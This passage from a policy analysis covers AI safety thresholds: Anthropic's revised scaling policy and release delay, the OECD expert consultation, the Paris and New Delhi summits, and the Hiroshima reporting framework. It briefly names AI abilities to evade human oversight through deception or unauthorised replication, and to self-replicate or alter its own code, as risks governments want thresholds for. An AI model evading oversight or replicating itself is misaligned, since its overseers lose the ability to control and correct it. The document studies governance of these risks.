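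In its announcement, Anthropic gave three more reasons. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that the US government was prioritizing competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

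The last of these reasons is the most convincing as a prediction, because a company that promises not to proceed without unattainable security has in effect promised to stop. But the commitment was meant to make the company stop when safeguards weren't good enough. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason to drop it, because Anthropic had been dealing with ambiguity by adding the stricter safeguards. The argument from competition depends on what rivals would do during a pause, which nobody knows.

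Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely agreed, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including in response to less careful competitors, so the change was within its rules. But this defence partly supports the critics, because a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection.

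The survey doesn't settle this dispute. The experts supported a pause when safeguards are inadequate, but the statement was about AI companies in general, not about what one company should do if its competitors refuse to pause.

### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic still commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's protections are worse.

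Neither commitment applies in the most worrying case, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Most of the other promises concern openness. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and grades its progress towards public safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. Since February, it has both weakened and strengthened these arrangements. In version 3.0, it promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. In April, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

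OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its safeguards depend on competitors. Its 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow AI development without regulators.

### A delay without a commitment

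In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued in November that developers needed to slow down, but that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the general release of one of its own models because its systems for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

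This is some evidence against the critics' bleakest prediction, since Anthropic accepted a costly delay that its policy may not have required. The cost may also have been smaller than the argument from competition implies. According to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company's shares rose on the news. But a delay of a few weeks is a much easier test than an indefinite pause, and Anthropic alone decided when to start the delay and what would count as enough progress to end it.

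Amodei wanted part of that decision made outside the company. He suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause in training is warranted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for the government to have the power to block or deter deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

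## What did the OECD and the Paris summit do with the answers?

The federal body that Amodei proposed could bind only companies subject to American law. In Seoul, 27 governments had made a broader plan to develop proposals for thresholds together before the Paris summit of February 2025. They had a little over four months left when the OECD's consultation closed on 1 October 2024.

### The Expert Group's reaction

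On 14 November 2024, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett and the OECD's Eunseo Choi presented preliminary results to the Expert Group on AI Futures. The group met straight after a plenary of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that had recently partnered with the OECD. GPAI delegates could attend, so some governments could have heard the results three months before the Paris summit. The OECD held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so the OECD's summary doesn't show whether any delegate responded.

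All the findings in the meeting summary reappear in the final white paper, but the summary leaves out compute thresholds, on which the experts were most divided. A delegate who read only the summary would have thought the respondents agreed more than they did.

The group was more cautious about thresholds than one might expect from the results. Participants wanted a well-reasoned basis for any threshold and thought the right one would depend on the application and sector. They gave speed limits as an example of a threshold past which danger rises substantially.

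Suppose a model's chance of rescuing an amateur's failed experiment stays near 1% until the model scores 60% on a virology test, then climbs to 30% by a score of 70% (invented figures). A threshold just below 60% would separate fairly harmless models from dangerous ones. If the chance instead rose by the same small amount with every point, a model just above any threshold would be barely more dangerous than one just below it, so the exact number would be harder to defend. Nobody has established which pattern AI risks follow, and the pattern may differ between risks.

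Some experts also distinguished how much risk a system creates, which researchers can study and better data can settle, from how much risk people should tolerate, which is a value judgement that data can't settle. The consultation's fourth question had combined the two, so an answer such as "expert assessment" could mean either that experts should measure the risk or that they should decide how much of it everyone else has to accept.

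Others said there was a significant gap between what people know how to measure and what they want to measure, and called for research on better metrics.

The group then discussed its own work for 2025. Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three project proposals, on AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and AI that is safe by design. The red lines project was the closest to the consultation and would have looked for lines that were both technically achievable and politically feasible. One expert thought it timely because parts of the EU's AI Act were about to take effect, but wanted to know which useful applications a ban might block.

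Participants were mostly interested in building scenarios, which they thought was the group's particular strength. The discussion settled on scenarios for how AI capabilities might develop and for how AI might affect areas such as healthcare and education. The capability scenarios could eventually help someone set a threshold, since they were supposed to define possible future abilities rigorously. But the summary records no plan for a second round of work on thresholds.

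### A proposal for interim thresholds

Outside groups, including the think tank Centre for Future Generations, asked the Paris summit for much more. The Centre's recommendations came from Bengüsu Özcan.

Özcan was encouraged that Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy for AI, wanted the summit to produce concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments. CFG proposed that governments agree that the world needs standardised thresholds, adopt interim ones straight away, settle on common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", and create national regulators by the end of 2025.

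The interim thresholds would cover a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code. Özcan combined these with an upper limit on training compute. Experts would turn the descriptions into numbers where they could, and later summits would revise them until a permanent body took over. She borrowed the division of labour from nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines what a national regulator should do and each country decides how to do it. Countries could also accept one another's assessments of low-risk models, so developers would not have to repeat the same procedure in every market.

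She mainly argued that AI is developing so quickly that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than having no standards while waiting for certainty. That is persuasive if governments revise the thresholds. The EU's experience suggests they may not, since its 10^25 FLOP threshold was still in place in late 2026 despite a legal duty to keep it up to date.

The proposal also doesn't make clear whether a model must exceed the compute limit as well as have one of the abilities. If both were required, a developer could avoid the thresholds by training a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay under the compute limit.

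### The session of 7 February 2025

Three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, held a two-hour session at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. It was an official side event within a scientific conference, so it wasn't part of the negotiations between governments.

According to the OECD's programme, Karine Perset, the head of its AI division, presented the expert survey. The panel that followed had the title "Why (or why not) thresholds?", which is the question that the survey had left out and the consultation had never put plainly. Its members came from several fields:

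- Jan Brauner, of the EU AI Office
- Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI
- Malcolm Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI
- Véronique Rouyer, of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency
- Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University

A second panel, on setting thresholds in practice, had speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK institute and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The session therefore included developers and public officials, two groups that were nearly absent from the consultation.

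Industry was already using thresholds by then. On the day of the session, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) described them as informing key decisions about developing and deploying models, but also as hard to establish because the technology moves fast and the understanding of its risks is at an early stage.

The OECD and the UK institute later published an account of the session. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", it reports the dispute about borrowing from nuclear power and aviation, but doesn't attribute either view. One reply was that nuclear power was once new too. It would be useful to know whether that came from Rouyer, who knows the history of nuclear regulation, or from someone who knows less about it.

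Several participants raised the more technical problem of translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Two developers might accept the same limit, such as an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. The first might believe that few criminals could make good use of its model and set the capability threshold at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The second might expect many capable criminals and set it at 20%. A model that solves 40% of the tasks would then need extra safeguards only at the second company, even though both had accepted the same risk limit.

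Participants thought uncertainty about risk modelling had already led developers to set thresholds in different ways. This is a problem for Koessler and colleagues' advice to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, because people could agree on how much risk is tolerable and still disagree about which models need protection.

The account also warns that numbers can hide value judgements. Somebody has to choose a limit of one in a million, even though it looks like a measurement. The Expert Group had made much the same distinction at a November meeting, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Trager presented there and moderated both panels in Paris.

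The organisers ended their account with three open questions:

- **Measurement.** Which methods of accounting and evaluation suit each type of threshold, and how can they be made harder to game?
- **Coordination.** How can AI specialists and other experts work together on thresholds and build a consensus?
- **Response.** What does effective governance look like, and what should happen when a system crosses a threshold?

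The questions on measurement and response are close to the fourth and fifth questions the OECD asked the public in July 2024. Respondents had offered many suggestions, from scenario planning to liability, but the organisers evidently didn't think these had settled either question. The organisers invited researchers to write to them at a UK government address. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members.

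### What the Paris summit agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) doesn't mention thresholds. It is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but wrote only that they "note the voluntary commitments" made there. On risk, they promised to keep addressing threats to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency.

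The session on 7 February had almost no chance of changing this, because the Council of the European Union circulated the text to national delegations that day, ready for adoption except for the number of participating countries. The preliminary results from November could have reached the drafters in time, but nothing in the statement suggests the drafters used them. The OECD appears only in a list of organisations whose work on AI the signatories acknowledged.

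The Seoul ministers had named two kinds of AI ability that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or unauthorised replication. They had not decided how much of either ability would be too much, and the Paris statement does not address the question. No government broke a promise, since the ministers had expressed only an ambition to develop proposals. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks with thresholds, as the voluntary commitments from Seoul required.

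Business Standard reported that 58 countries signed the Paris statement, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The UK's AI Safety Institute had just co-hosted the session on thresholds, so the UK's decision not to sign doesn't imply a lack of interest in them.

### New Delhi, a year later

The next summit was held in India in February 2026, almost six months after the final results were published. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration contains no thresholds either. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. It also refers to a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, which countries can use if they choose.

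Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration left out thresholds, but all of the 27 countries that had set out in Seoul to identify them together endorsed it, except Nigeria and Türkiye.

Companies also made voluntary promises in New Delhi, including one to generate evidence about how people use AI in the real world, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That evidence might help set thresholds based on use or reach, but TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly refer to the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risk. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

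Politics explains at least part of this. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Other countries could still set international thresholds without American support, but these would do little to constrain the US companies that had built most of the leading models.

The governments that adopted the Seoul aim have not agreed on any joint thresholds through the summits. The closest thing to an international threshold is still the EU's compute threshold, which predates the consultation.

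### Whose report is it?

Schuett and colleagues published the full results as a white paper on 29 August 2025, almost eleven months after the consultation closed and more than six months after the Paris summit. The paper appeared on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the Centre for the Governance of AI also lists it among its research.

Three of the six authors (Choi, Perset and Kasumi Sugimoto) list their affiliation as OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy hub. The OECD had described both exercises as its work, but it doesn't appear to have published its own edition of the report, and there is no sign that its member governments have adopted a position on thresholds. A paper by staff and outside researchers doesn't commit those governments to anything.

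Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative" and offer them as evidence for policy discussions. They don't recommend a specific figure for any threshold. They propose further work to develop threat models, design a process for stakeholder panels, find ways for accredited outsiders to verify thresholds, and deal with conflicts of interest, but they don't assign any of this work to a particular body.

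The consultation did not necessarily influence the EU's Code of Practice, even though companies are asked under the Code to define several tiers of capability, which the surveyed experts had also favoured. Brauner, from the EU AI Office, was on the panel that followed Perset's presentation in Paris. However, the Code came out in July 2025, before the white paper, and leading developers had been using capability tiers since 2023, so the Code's drafters could have thought of them without the OECD's results.

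### The Hiroshima reporting framework

An obvious place for the OECD to use the findings was a questionnaire it launched in February 2025, four months after the consultation closed. In 2023 the G7 countries had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies follow the code, and it created the questionnaire, which any organisation can complete and publish.

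The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, by Brookings' count, and none of them mentions thresholds. The closest questions cover how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks", whether it uses quantitative measures of risk, and how it tests whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. A company could describe its thresholds in response to these three questions, but it could also answer them without having any thresholds.

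The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 organisations' reports, found that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. This is poor evidence that the consultation had any effect, because the large developers had written their policies before it or had promised in Seoul to write them.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page traces the framework to the G7 code's eleven actions and to a task force of participating organisations, and doesn't mention the work on thresholds.

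The OECD had the complete findings by the time it launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) did not list thresholds among the changes it announced, which include a simpler form for small businesses, separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and coverage of newer technology such as AI agents.

The choice makes some sense because the organisations that have submitted reports include a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP, which have little use for a threshold on helping to build biological weapons. But the new version of the form lets the OECD ask different organisations different questions, so it could ask only model developers about thresholds.

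The two projects shared at least one member of staff, Choi. On the *Projects* page of her personal website, she lists the consultation, the Paris panel and version 2.0 of the framework among the work she contributed to. She could easily have carried ideas from one project to the other, but her list doesn't show that she did.

On 2 October 2026, the OECD published reports from organisations including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't review, screen or verify submissions before publishing them, so if a developer reports that its model is below a threshold, readers have to rely on the developer's own claim.
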